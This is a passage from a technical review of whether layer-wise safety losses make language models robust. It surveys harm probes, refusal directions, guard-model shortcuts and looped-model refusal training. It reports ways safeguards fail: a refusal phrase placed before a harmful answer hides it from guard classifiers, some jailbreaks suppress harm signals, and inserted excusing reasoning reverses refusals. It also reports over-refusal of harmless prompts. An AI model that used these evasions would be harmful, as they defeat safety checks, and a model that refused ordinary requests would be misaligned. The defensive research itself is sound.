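A harm label also carries very little information. It has only two possible values, while CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and a next-token loss has tens of thousands of possible answers. If a crude cue is enough to classify the training examples correctly, a loss on that label does nothing to preserve the information that distinguishes a request for a poison from a request for its antidote. Ordinary language modelling does preserve it, as long as that objective stays in the training mix. If the output loss covers only refusals to harmful prompts,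 both losses reward the same crude cue. Harmless instructions in the training data, or a penalty for moving hidden states away from their original values, would then preserve the information, as the reconstruction term does in Wang and colleagues' remedy.

The effect should also depend on how the loss reads the layer. A probe has its own weights, so it can read harm in whatever form the layer already holds it. A loss that requires a refusal through the shared output head has to bring the middle layer closer to the format of the last one. In a modern chat model that is a much larger change, and it should interfere more with the layers above. *BitSkip* (2025) attributes its poor early exits to conflicting gradients in a shared head, but it used a small dataset and heavily compressed weights, and LayerSkip made a shared head work in far larger models.

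Contrastive supervision gives the middle layer a better target than the label. It trains the layer to produce similar hidden states for a harmful request and its rewordings, and different ones for harmless requests that contain the same alarming words. This target is closer to the definition of a harm representation, but the loss produces invariance only to the changes in its training data, and an attacker can use others.

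Hidden states in a large language model should have enough room to store a harm label, since they have thousands of dimensions and the label needs only one direction. Width helps less with computing the label. A loss at layer 3 can use only what three layers can compute, so an early loss is more likely to produce features based on vocabulary. Placing the loss later leaves fewer layers to use the result.

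In a transformer, unlike a ResNet, attention gives layer 13 access to the layer-12 states of every earlier token. If the safety loss applies only to the last token of the prompt, it doesn't directly push the other tokens' states to discard detail, so later layers can still recover that detail from them. This should limit how much information is lost, but it also lets later layers bypass the supervised signal. Applying the loss to every token would largely remove this bypass and make the model more like the ResNet that lost accuracy.

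## What would a safety loss find at each layer, and could a shortcut satisfy it?

A chat model's middle layers already respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts before any safety loss is applied to them, and a small classifier can often tell the two apart from the hidden states alone. Training a layer to make this distinction may therefore change little. Its effect depends on whether the classifier was detecting the harm itself or the words and phrasing that tend to come with it.

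### Where harm and refusal appear in ordinary chat models

Earlier studies disagreed about whether jailbreaks take effect in a model's low, middle or deep layers. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024), Gao, Geng and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples of around 100 prompts. They repeated the analysis with 32,507 prompts on Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model. Jailbreaks moved the last token's hidden state out of the region occupied by harmful prompts without a jailbreak. The shift began in the low layers and was largest in the low and middle layers.

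Gao and colleagues also concluded that harmful and benign prompts overlap in most layers, with no flat boundary separating them. They based this on two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, where two groups can overlap even if a flat boundary separates them in the full space of thousands of dimensions.

Classifiers that use the full hidden state do much better. Liu, He and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*). Probes on intermediate layers were up to 99% accurate before the model had produced any output, and the signal often persisted in jailbreak prompts that the model went on to answer.

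An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, shows that using more layers is not always better. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the model on safe and unsafe responses and passed its hidden states through a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Plots of these features showed little separation between safe and unsafe behaviour in layers 0 to 6, some in layers 7 to 14, nearly complete separation in layers 15 to 23, and less in the last two layers.

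They then used the directions of the features that differed most as the starting point for low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's frozen weights. After safety training, a judge model scored the answers.

| Layers that supplied the safety directions | Safe answers | Harmfulness (1 to 5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting point) | 87.6% | 1.56 |
| Layer 5 | 95.4% | 1.27 |
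| Layer 15 | 95.4% | 1.22 |
| Layer 20 | 96.2% | 1.21 |
| Layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% | 1.17 |
| All 26 layers | 92.4% | 1.38 |

Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the drop with all 26 layers to noise from layers that carry no safety information. This can't fully explain the drop, because layer 5 lies in the range where they saw minimal separation, yet its directions alone worked nearly as well as those of layer 20. The comparison is also about where to start the adapters, not where to apply a loss. They did try a loss that penalises hidden states for leaving the safety subspace. On its own, it raised the share of safe answers from 87.6% to 90.4%, but adding it to the better starting point lowered the share from 96.8% to 95.2%.

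Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. For each of two base models, the researchers copied in selected weights from a safety-trained model with the same architecture. They then counted refusals on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model originally answered.

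| Refusals out of 30 harmful prompts | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attention weights copied | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, feed-forward weights copied | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights copied | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward weights copied | 21 | 4 | 17 |

They next added the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, choosing at each step the block that produced the most refusals. In all six searches, layers 8 to 11 came first. In five of the six, adding another block at some point reduced refusals, so the blocks' effects don't simply add up.

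The two model pairs still differed. In the Llama pair, copying the first half of the network gave 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and copying the second half gave none, while in the Qwen pair the second half did at least as well as the first on all three benchmarks. Copying all the feed-forward weights made the Qwen model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, whereas copying attention weights caused none of these refusals. So at least in the Qwen pair, the copied weights partly carried an indiscriminate tendency to refuse. Each test used at most 30 prompts, so the exact counts matter less than the agreement on layers 8 to 11.

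A probe can therefore detect harm at many depths, while the weights that make a base model refuse seem more concentrated. This would make sense if harm and refusal were different signals.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The main evidence for a separation comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Chat software adds a few formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the answer. Removing these tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, so Zhao and colleagues compared the last instruction token with the last formatting token.

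They measured whether a hidden state lay closer to the average for harmful instructions that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{harm}}$, or to the average for harmless ones that it accepted, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$. One version of this score is

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harm}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{safe}}).$$

The cases that distinguish harmfulness from refusal are the model's mistakes, in which it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last instruction token, the harmful requests it accepted grouped with other harmful requests, and the harmless ones it refused grouped with other harmless ones. At the final formatting token, requests grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them, regardless of whether they were harmful.

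To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless instruction with a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the refusal-like word was the right answer for a harmless request. Adding the harm direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things.

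Some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal, so a detector based on the harm signal can still catch them. Zhao and colleagues built one from Qwen2 that caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) found that other jailbreaks suppress the harm signal itself while the model processes the prompt. That signal could still reappear once the model began to write the harmful answer. A loss applied only at the end of the prompt would not directly train this later signal.

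#### The four-model panel

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how far the separation holds in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. In GPT-OSS, the harm direction at the instruction token and the later refusal direction had a cosine of 0.16 (an angle of about 81 degrees). But the cosine depended heavily on where the directions were compared. When both came from the instruction token, it was 0.977, because the prompts used to construct them largely overlapped. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49.

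Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction with the moral-judgement direction, which separates approving from disapproving verdicts, at the token where the model commits to an answer. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. Hidden states at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions can easily have a cosine of 0.4. The measured values therefore show no detectable link between refusal and moral judgement, but they don't show that the two are independent.

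The causal test asks which information changes the refusal signal. It takes two closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about handling it honestly, and copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other. For a readout $r$, either refusal or moral judgement, the transfer score is

$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ when the copy covers only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change in } r \text{ when the copy covers everything}}.$$

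In OLMo, copying 3, 8 and 16 directions instead of 1 raised the moral judgement score from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. The refusal score rose from 0.03 to 0.27 with 3 directions, but was 0.22 with 8 and 0.24 with 16. Copying the harm direction alone gave a refusal score of 0.33. So refusal in OLMo appears to depend on a narrow harm signal, and not on most of the moral information the model uses to judge right and wrong. Results from the other three models complicate this account.

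| Model | Refusal, harm direction alone | Refusal, wider moral directions | Moral judgement, wider moral directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 | Refusal follows a narrow harm signal |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | about 0.66 | Unresolved with 19 pairs of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | Refusal depends on broad moral content |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | not tested | not tested | Correlations point to a harm signal |

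Llama is the clear exception. Removing its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions left it near 0.747. In OLMo, removing the corresponding direction had almost no effect on moral judgement. Even the OLMo result is less certain than it looks from the averages, because it rests on 42 pairs of requests and a confidence interval for the related difference between judgement and refusal runs from -0.07 to 0.39. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one graded set, so its refusals may not be typical.

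Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the test with the appended question. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. It seemed to reverse 23% in Llama, but in a controlled rerun with changes of equal size, it reversed none and pushed the replies towards "safe". The separation of harm from refusal is therefore well supported in several models, but the causal evidence does not cover all of them.

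Post-training seems to create most of the refusal signal. In checkpoints from throughout OLMo's training, the directions for moral content formed during pretraining and rotated by about 40 degrees when safety training began. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. A safety loss on a middle layer would therefore have access to a good deal of relevant information from pretraining and to a much newer signal that controls refusal.

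In reasoning models, a harm loss at the end of the prompt acts before much of the decision to refuse has happened, because these models write out a chain of thought before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the decision often forms during that text. The researchers fixed the first sentence of the chain of thought in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and let the model continue 15 times. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the opening had the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and 0.00 when the opening described someone asking the model how to do it. In GPT-OSS, the decision formed more gradually, and Reblitz-Richardson reversed 6 of 10 refusals (5 of 10 in a repeat) by inserting reasoning that excused the request.

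### What is left for the loss to teach

Suppose a linear probe at layer $l$ outputs the probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h_l + b)$ that a prompt is harmful, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for harmful prompts and $y = 0$ for harmless ones, the usual loss and its gradient are

$$\ell = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_l} = (p - y)\, w .$$

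The factor $p - y$ is the probe's error. If the probe already classifies a prompt correctly and confidently, the error is close to zero, so the prompt contributes almost nothing to training. If harm is readable at layer $l$ from the start, this is true of most of the training set.

The remaining gradient always lies along $w$, the direction that the probe already uses, so training pushes harmful and harmless prompts further apart along $w$. This strengthens a representation of harm if $w$ reflects the meaning of a request, or a vocabulary detector if $w$ reflects vocabulary. When the probe trains together with the model, $w$ can turn towards a better feature, but only the examples that the current feature gets wrong push it that way.

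#### An invented example

In a hypothetical training set, half the prompts are harmful, and the word "explosive" appears in 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. An early layer can detect the word but not the meaning of the sentence.

Without any information, the best the layer can do is give every prompt a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms). With the word, it can output 0.95 when the word is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The average loss is then

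$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199 \text{ nats}.$$

The layer has removed 71% of the loss without representing what any prompt means. The average error, $|p - y|$, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, so the gradient that could build a better feature is about a fifth of its initial strength.

Rewording shows what the layer has failed to learn.

| Prompt | Contains the word | Probability of harm | Loss |
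|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: "How do I build an explosive?" | Yes | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| The same request: "How do I build something that blows up?" | No | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| Harmless: "How do airport scanners detect an explosive?" | Yes | 0.95 | 2.996 |

If an attacker rewords every harmful prompt to avoid the word, the layer detects none of them, down from 95%. Its average loss over all prompts, harmful and harmless, rises to 1.597 nats, more than twice the loss from guessing. Applying the same loss at ten layers would not help if all ten relied on the word, because a single rewording would defeat them all.

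The argument's weakest point is that the shortcut in the example still leaves a loss of 0.199, which a layer can lower if it can compute what a request means and so handle the exceptions. The shortcut should therefore be most likely where meaning is hardest to compute, in early layers and small models, and where the training data contains few exceptions. Only experiments can show whether real systems behave this way.

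### Do harm classifiers fall for it?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested harm probes on Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on the same task. High accuracy on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states represent harm.

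They then trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval, and tested the probes on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

| Accuracy on AdvBench | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

All these probes had reached at least 94% on familiar data. The middle and last layers did a little better than the first, but no layer generalised well. These figures may exaggerate the failure, because AdvBench contains only harmful prompts. A probe whose threshold is in the wrong place can score near zero there even if it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

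In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. So the probes had learned both trigger words and the typical form of a malicious request.

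When instructed to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the same models scored at least 96.5% on each of four datasets. The models therefore had this knowledge somewhere in their computation, but the probes had learned to detect something easier. This is worrying for a per-layer loss, because such a loss would train the model itself towards whatever the probe had learned to detect.

Poor generalisation isn't inevitable, though. Liu and colleagues' detector, which combines probes from several layers, stayed above 94% accuracy under adversarial attack. Zhao and colleagues found a harm signal at the last instruction token that still separated harmful from harmless requests when the model's behaviour was wrong. The choice of token, layers and training prompts evidently makes a large difference.

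#### The refusal cue in guard models

Training a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label text as harmful or harmless, resembles the proposed loss more closely because the label loss updates the network's own weights. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut and traced it to the data.

WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of them, 10,651, are refusals, and all of these are labelled "unharmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Because responses with a refusal phrase are almost always labelled harmless in these datasets, a guard model can lower its loss on them without using the rest of the text.

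To test whether guards do this, Feng and colleagues put a refusal in front of harmful answers and left the answers unchanged. The table gives the share of all 282 harmful test answers that a guard caught on their own but missed when any of three refusals came first. For comparison, it gives the same figure for three sentences without a refusal, such as a statement about the capital of France.

| Guard model | Training data | Missed after a refusal | Missed after another sentence |
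|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the harmful answers, so a single polite sentence hid more than half of those WildGuard could detect. More complete refusals had stronger effects, and while "I cannot" alone hid 4.6% of the harmful answers, the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" hid 21.4%. In the three model families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, the smaller model was usually more vulnerable, as one would expect from the invented example.

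Misclassifying the whole response as a refusal explains only part of the refusal phrase's effect on the guards' harm verdicts. WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether a response refuses, and that verdict changed in only 62% of the cases where its harm verdict changed. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figure was 19%.

These classifiers classify responses, while most proposed per-layer losses train layers to classify prompts, so the same cue may not carry over. But a model trained with a per-layer loss should learn shortcuts in the same way. Each classifier could use all of its layers and still learned a cue that was reliable in its training data, and a loss at layer 12 leaves fewer layers for computing something better.

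The easiest cue may also differ between models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs and measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two copies of one pretrained model, safety-trained with the examples in a different order, failed on nearly the same prompts (correlation 0.984). The correlation was lower between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data (0.811), and only slightly lower still when the pretraining data differed (0.779). The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against a model from a separate run in only 27% of cases.

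One plausible explanation is that safety training builds on whichever features a particular pretraining run made easy to use. The correlations don't identify those features, so this is a guess. If it is right, a per-layer loss could strengthen different cues in two models trained on identical data.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Even a probe that generalises to reworded prompts and is not fooled by alarming words shows only that a simple classifier can extract the information. That can be true even of an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tried to recover two hidden variables from the features of a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 features, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly. This works because, given enough random combinations of the input, some weighted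 sum of them will approximate nearly any smooth quantity.

They propose running the prediction in reverse as well. If $z$ is the property and $f$ the vector of features, the usual test asks how well $f$ predicts $z$. The reverse test asks how much of the variation in $f$ is predictable from $z$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \hat f(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E} f\rVert^2},$$

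where $\hat f(z)$ is the best linear prediction of the features from the property. In the random network this was about 0.2. In a network that they had trained to recover the variables, with a penalty on large weights, it was close to 1. The ordinary probe could not tell the two networks apart. The experiments used simulated data and vision models, but hidden states in language models have thousands of dimensions, so the warning should apply to them too.

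A high reverse score would still not show that the model uses the property. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson found that the direction with the largest variance in one set of moral contrasts was also the one most aligned with harm, but changing it had almost no effect on refusal or moral judgement. *SafeDepth* likewise found prompts that registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to harmful answers.

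To show that a model uses a feature, an experiment has to change the feature and observe what happens downstream. Copying hidden states between matched requests does this, and so does adding a harm direction and asking the model whether the request is harmful. The experiment also has to compare the intervention with random changes of the same size, a control that the Llama result failed.

### Can better data or later layers remove the shortcut?

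Defenders of per-layer losses can fairly reply that the shortcut comes from the training data and that the data can change. Developers can add harmful requests without the usual words and harmless requests that contain them. In the invented example, this makes the word less useful:

| How often the word predicts the label | Loss from using the word alone |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.199 nats |
| 75% | 0.562 nats |
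| 50% | 0.693 nats |

At 50%, the word alone doesn't help, so the layer can lower its loss only by finding something else. At 75%, a better feature could still reduce the loss by up to 0.562 nats, nearly three times as much as with the original data. The added prompts need to match in form as well as vocabulary, because the probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues also relied on phrasing. Reblitz-Richardson's paired requests are a reasonable model for this, because the requests in each pair have similar wording but different purposes.

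The best evidence that varied data works comes from the two guard models trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. For these two guards, putting a refusal before a harmful answer had little more effect than putting an unrelated sentence there. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the guards also differ in their base models and training methods, and nobody trained the same model separately on each kind of data.

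Layer 3 also learns from the output loss and from any auxiliary losses higher up. If the loss at layer 20 depends on what a request means, it will push layer 3 to keep the word order and context needed to determine that meaning. This should keep layer 3 from discarding information that later layers need, as happened in networks whose early modules were trained in isolation.

But a layer can keep the information and still use the shortcut. Layer 3 can hold both the context that layer 20 needs and a strong trigger-word signal, and the signal alone can keep layer 3's loss low. The residual stream then carries that signal to later layers. If it predicts the label as well at layer 20 as at layer 3, training puts little pressure on layer 20 to compute anything more. The guard models suggest that this can happen, since they learned the cue even though their loss was at the output and its gradient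 reached every layer. Later layers help only if their training includes prompts on which the cue fails.

There seem to be no direct tests of this point. A useful test would train copies of the same model with a harm loss at an early layer, add a second harm loss at a higher layer in some of them, and compare the copies on reworded harmful requests and matched harmless ones. It would also need to vary how many exceptions to the cue the training set contains, because the benefit of the higher loss should depend on that number.

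A shortcut can also be removed after training. Feng and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that carried the refusal cue and suppressed them without retraining. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers that an opening refusal hid from the guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. The repair also worked for refusals placed elsewhere in the response, but it requires knowing which cue to look for.

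Since harm is often readable already, a per-layer loss might help more by strengthening the link between harm and refusal than by making harm easier to read. *HARC* does this by fine-tuning a model so that activations along its harm and refusal directions rise together, both in the prompt and in the answer. The benefit depends on how well the harm direction tracks harm. If it tracks trigger words instead, the model will refuse more reliably in response to those words.

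## Does training refusal at every depth make a model safe at every depth?

Recurrent-depth models allow an unusually direct test of refusal training at several depths. They apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and the user can stop after any loop and read out an answer. Azizi and colleagues measured how much refusal remains when such models run fewer loops, and then trained refusal at every loop. This training helped mainly when the model ran the fewest loops, and it protected against jailbreaks no better than training on the last loop alone.

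### What happens when the model runs fewer loops

With $x$ for the input, $f$ for the shared block and $g$ for the output head, a model that runs $r$ loops computes

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \quad k = 0, \dots, r-1, \qquad \text{answer} = g(h_r).$$

The number of loops is a setting, so a company can lower it to save money without changing any weights. Azizi and colleagues were concerned with this ordinary decision rather than an attacker. In their scenario, the company checks that the answers are still good enough but doesn't repeat the safety tests.

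They studied four versions of Ouro, at 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, each with and without extra reasoning training. The versions with this training are called "Thinking". Ouro runs all its layers in each loop, and its developers trained it with four loops. The second model family, Huginn-0125, repeats only a middle block of layers, and its developers trained it with an average of 32 repetitions.

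Each model answered 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and a judge model labelled the answers. Azizi and colleagues report two measures. The refusal gap is how much more often a model refuses harmful prompts than harmless ones, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that received real help. Broken text can distort both. With few loops, a model often produces useless text that stays on topic and never refuses, and the judge can mislabel it as harmful help. One answer about evading plagiarism detectors ended in ".com" repeated more than 180 times. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same answer, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice.

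The results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking were:

| Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy | Answers to harmful prompts that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| 2 | +0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 | 0.992 |
| 3 | +0.785 | 0.054 | 0.792 | 0.996 |
| 4 (full depth) | +0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 | 1.000 |

At two loops, half the usual computation, the model kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems, while harmful compliance rose from 0.038 to 0.205. Nearly all of its answers passed the filter, so the rise isn't due to broken text. The one-loop figures are less certain because only 98 answers to harmful prompts remained.

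The larger Thinking model remained safer at reduced depth. Its harmful compliance was 0.035 at full depth, 0.054 at two loops and 0.344 at one loop. At one loop, 96% of its answers were still coherent. In one of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that insider trading is illegal, then outlined how to do it in its reply.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, also reports that the model's answers became less harmful as it ran more loops. This continued at five to eight loops, more than were used in training.

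It is less clear that refusal fades faster than other abilities. To compare them, Azizi and colleagues divided each one-loop result by its full-depth value and subtracted:

$$\frac{\text{refusal gap at one loop}}{\text{refusal gap at full depth}} - \frac{\text{accuracy at one loop}}{\text{accuracy at full depth}}.$$

For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, this difference is $0.161 - 0.398 = -0.237$, with a 95% interval from -0.430 to -0.046. The values for the other two models tested this way were also negative, but both intervals included zero.

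A further check compared the probabilities of two fixed sentences, one beginning to comply and one refusing, without generating any text. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking assigned the complying sentence a higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop. For harmless prompts, the figure barely changed (76% and 78%). Ouro-1.4B also shifted towards compliance on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did not, so the evidence for the larger model comes only from its written answers.

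### What the later loops contribute

A linear probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts almost as well after one loop as after four. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, it scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The prompt has passed through every layer once by the end of the first loop, so this is not a result about early layers. The probe may have learned typical wording as well as harm, as other harm probes have.

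The refusal direction took longer to form. Azizi and colleagues computed one after each loop by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts the model answered from the average on prompts it refused. The cosine similarity between the one-loop and full-depth directions was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking also kept the most refusal at one loop, but with only three models, this is at most weak evidence that the two are linked.

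Removing the direction at full depth tested whether refusal depends on it.

| Refusal rate on harmful prompts, full depth | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.950 | 0.130 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.980 | 0.750 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.950 | 0.890 |

In Ouro-1.4B, the refusal gap fell from +0.800 to +0.080 and harmful compliance rose from 0.050 to 0.850. The two Thinking models mostly kept refusing, so a single direction explains much less of their behaviour.

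The reverse test added the full-depth direction to the hidden states of a model running one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the refusal rate rose from 0.320 to 0.910 on harmful prompts and from 0.490 to 0.690 on harmless ones, which moved the gap between them from -0.170 to +0.220. A random direction of the same length moved the gap to -0.050, so nearly a third of the improvement could come from disturbing the hidden states in any way. In the other two models, adding the full-depth direction raised both refusal rates by similar amounts, so the gap barely changed.

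Ouro-1.4B-Thinking is therefore well described as a model that recognises harm but lacks the final step to refusal. For the other models, one missing direction is at most part of the explanation.

The models' own early-exit rules offer no protection either. These rules stop the looping when further loops are unlikely to help, but the models ran almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless prompts. The averages never differed by more than 0.058 of a loop.

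### Training refusal at a random loop

Standard safety training applies its loss only to the answer after the last loop, so it doesn't directly train the model to refuse at earlier loops. Azizi and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on Ouro-1.4B. For each of the three versions, they trained small adapters on 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 worked mathematics problems, changing only where the loss applied.

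- The final-loop loss is $\ell(g(h_4), y)$, where $y$ is the desired answer and $\ell$ the usual next-token loss.
- The exit-gate mixture supervises a weighted mixture of all the loops, with weights from the model's own early-exit rule.
- The random-loop loss draws one loop $k$ for each training example, with equal probability, and applies $\ell(g(h_k), y)$.

Averaged over the random draw, the last of these is

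$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\ell(g(h_k), y)\big] = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \ell(g(h_k), y),$$

which is deep supervision with equal weights, at the cost of one loss per example.

| Ouro-1.4B at one loop | Refusal gap | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harmful compliance | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | +0.264 | 0.400 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| Final-loop loss | +0.118 | 0.865 | 0.009 | 0.896 |
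| Exit-gate mixture | +0.066 | 0.926 | 0.009 | 0.881 |
| Random-loop loss | +0.399 | 0.585 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

The first two methods matched the third on harmful compliance, but they did so by refusing nearly everything, including harmless prompts. Both distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well than the released model did. For example, after final-loop training, the one-loop model declined to list treatments for schizophrenia, while the version trained at random loops described them.

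Random-loop training was clearly the best of the three, but the model was still not usable at this depth. It refused almost all harmful prompts and also refused 58.5% of harmless ones.

Azizi and colleagues also tested whether better harmless examples would fix this. They added 700 harmless prompts that sound dangerous to one random-loop run and 700 ordinary instructions to another. At one loop, the two models refused 46.5% and 42.5% of harmless prompts, while the original random-loop run refused 49.5% in the same comparison. If the model had been relying on alarming words, the first addition should have helped more. One loop may be too little computation to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, or 700 examples may have been too few.

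#### Three training seeds

Repeating the final-loop and random-loop training with three random seeds each confirmed the one-loop result. The averages also show how quickly the advantage shrinks with depth.

| Loops | Refusal gap, final-loop loss | Refusal gap, random-loop loss | Harmless refusals, final-loop loss | Harmless refusals, random-loop loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.066 | +0.430 | 0.899 | 0.549 |
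| 2 | +0.614 | +0.693 | 0.362 | 0.283 |
| 3 | +0.748 | +0.774 | 0.222 | 0.198 |
| 4 | +0.765 | +0.796 | 0.203 | 0.174 |

At one loop, every random-loop run had a larger gap than every final-loop run. At two loops, the setting a company would be more likely to choose, the ranges overlapped (0.644 to 0.733 for the random-loop runs, 0.539 to 0.669 for the final-loop runs).

Random-loop training reduced mathematics accuracy at full depth little, if at all. In the main run, accuracy stayed at the released model's 0.783. Over three seeds it averaged 0.750, compared with 0.789 for final-loop training. The difference is about five problems on a 120-problem test, too few to tell whether weighting the loops equally harms the final answer, as it did in some image networks.

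#### Huginn-0125

Huginn can run at a wider range of depths. The released model rarely refuses, even at full depth, so Azizi and colleagues first gave it final-loop safety training and then compared the resulting model with the random-loop version.

| Loops | Harmful compliance, final-loop loss | Harmful compliance, random-loop loss | Refusal gap, final-loop loss | Refusal gap, random-loop loss |
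|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.008 | -0.194 | +0.003 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.027 | -0.050 | +0.119 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.040 | +0.453 | +0.379 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.027 | +0.523 | +0.458 |
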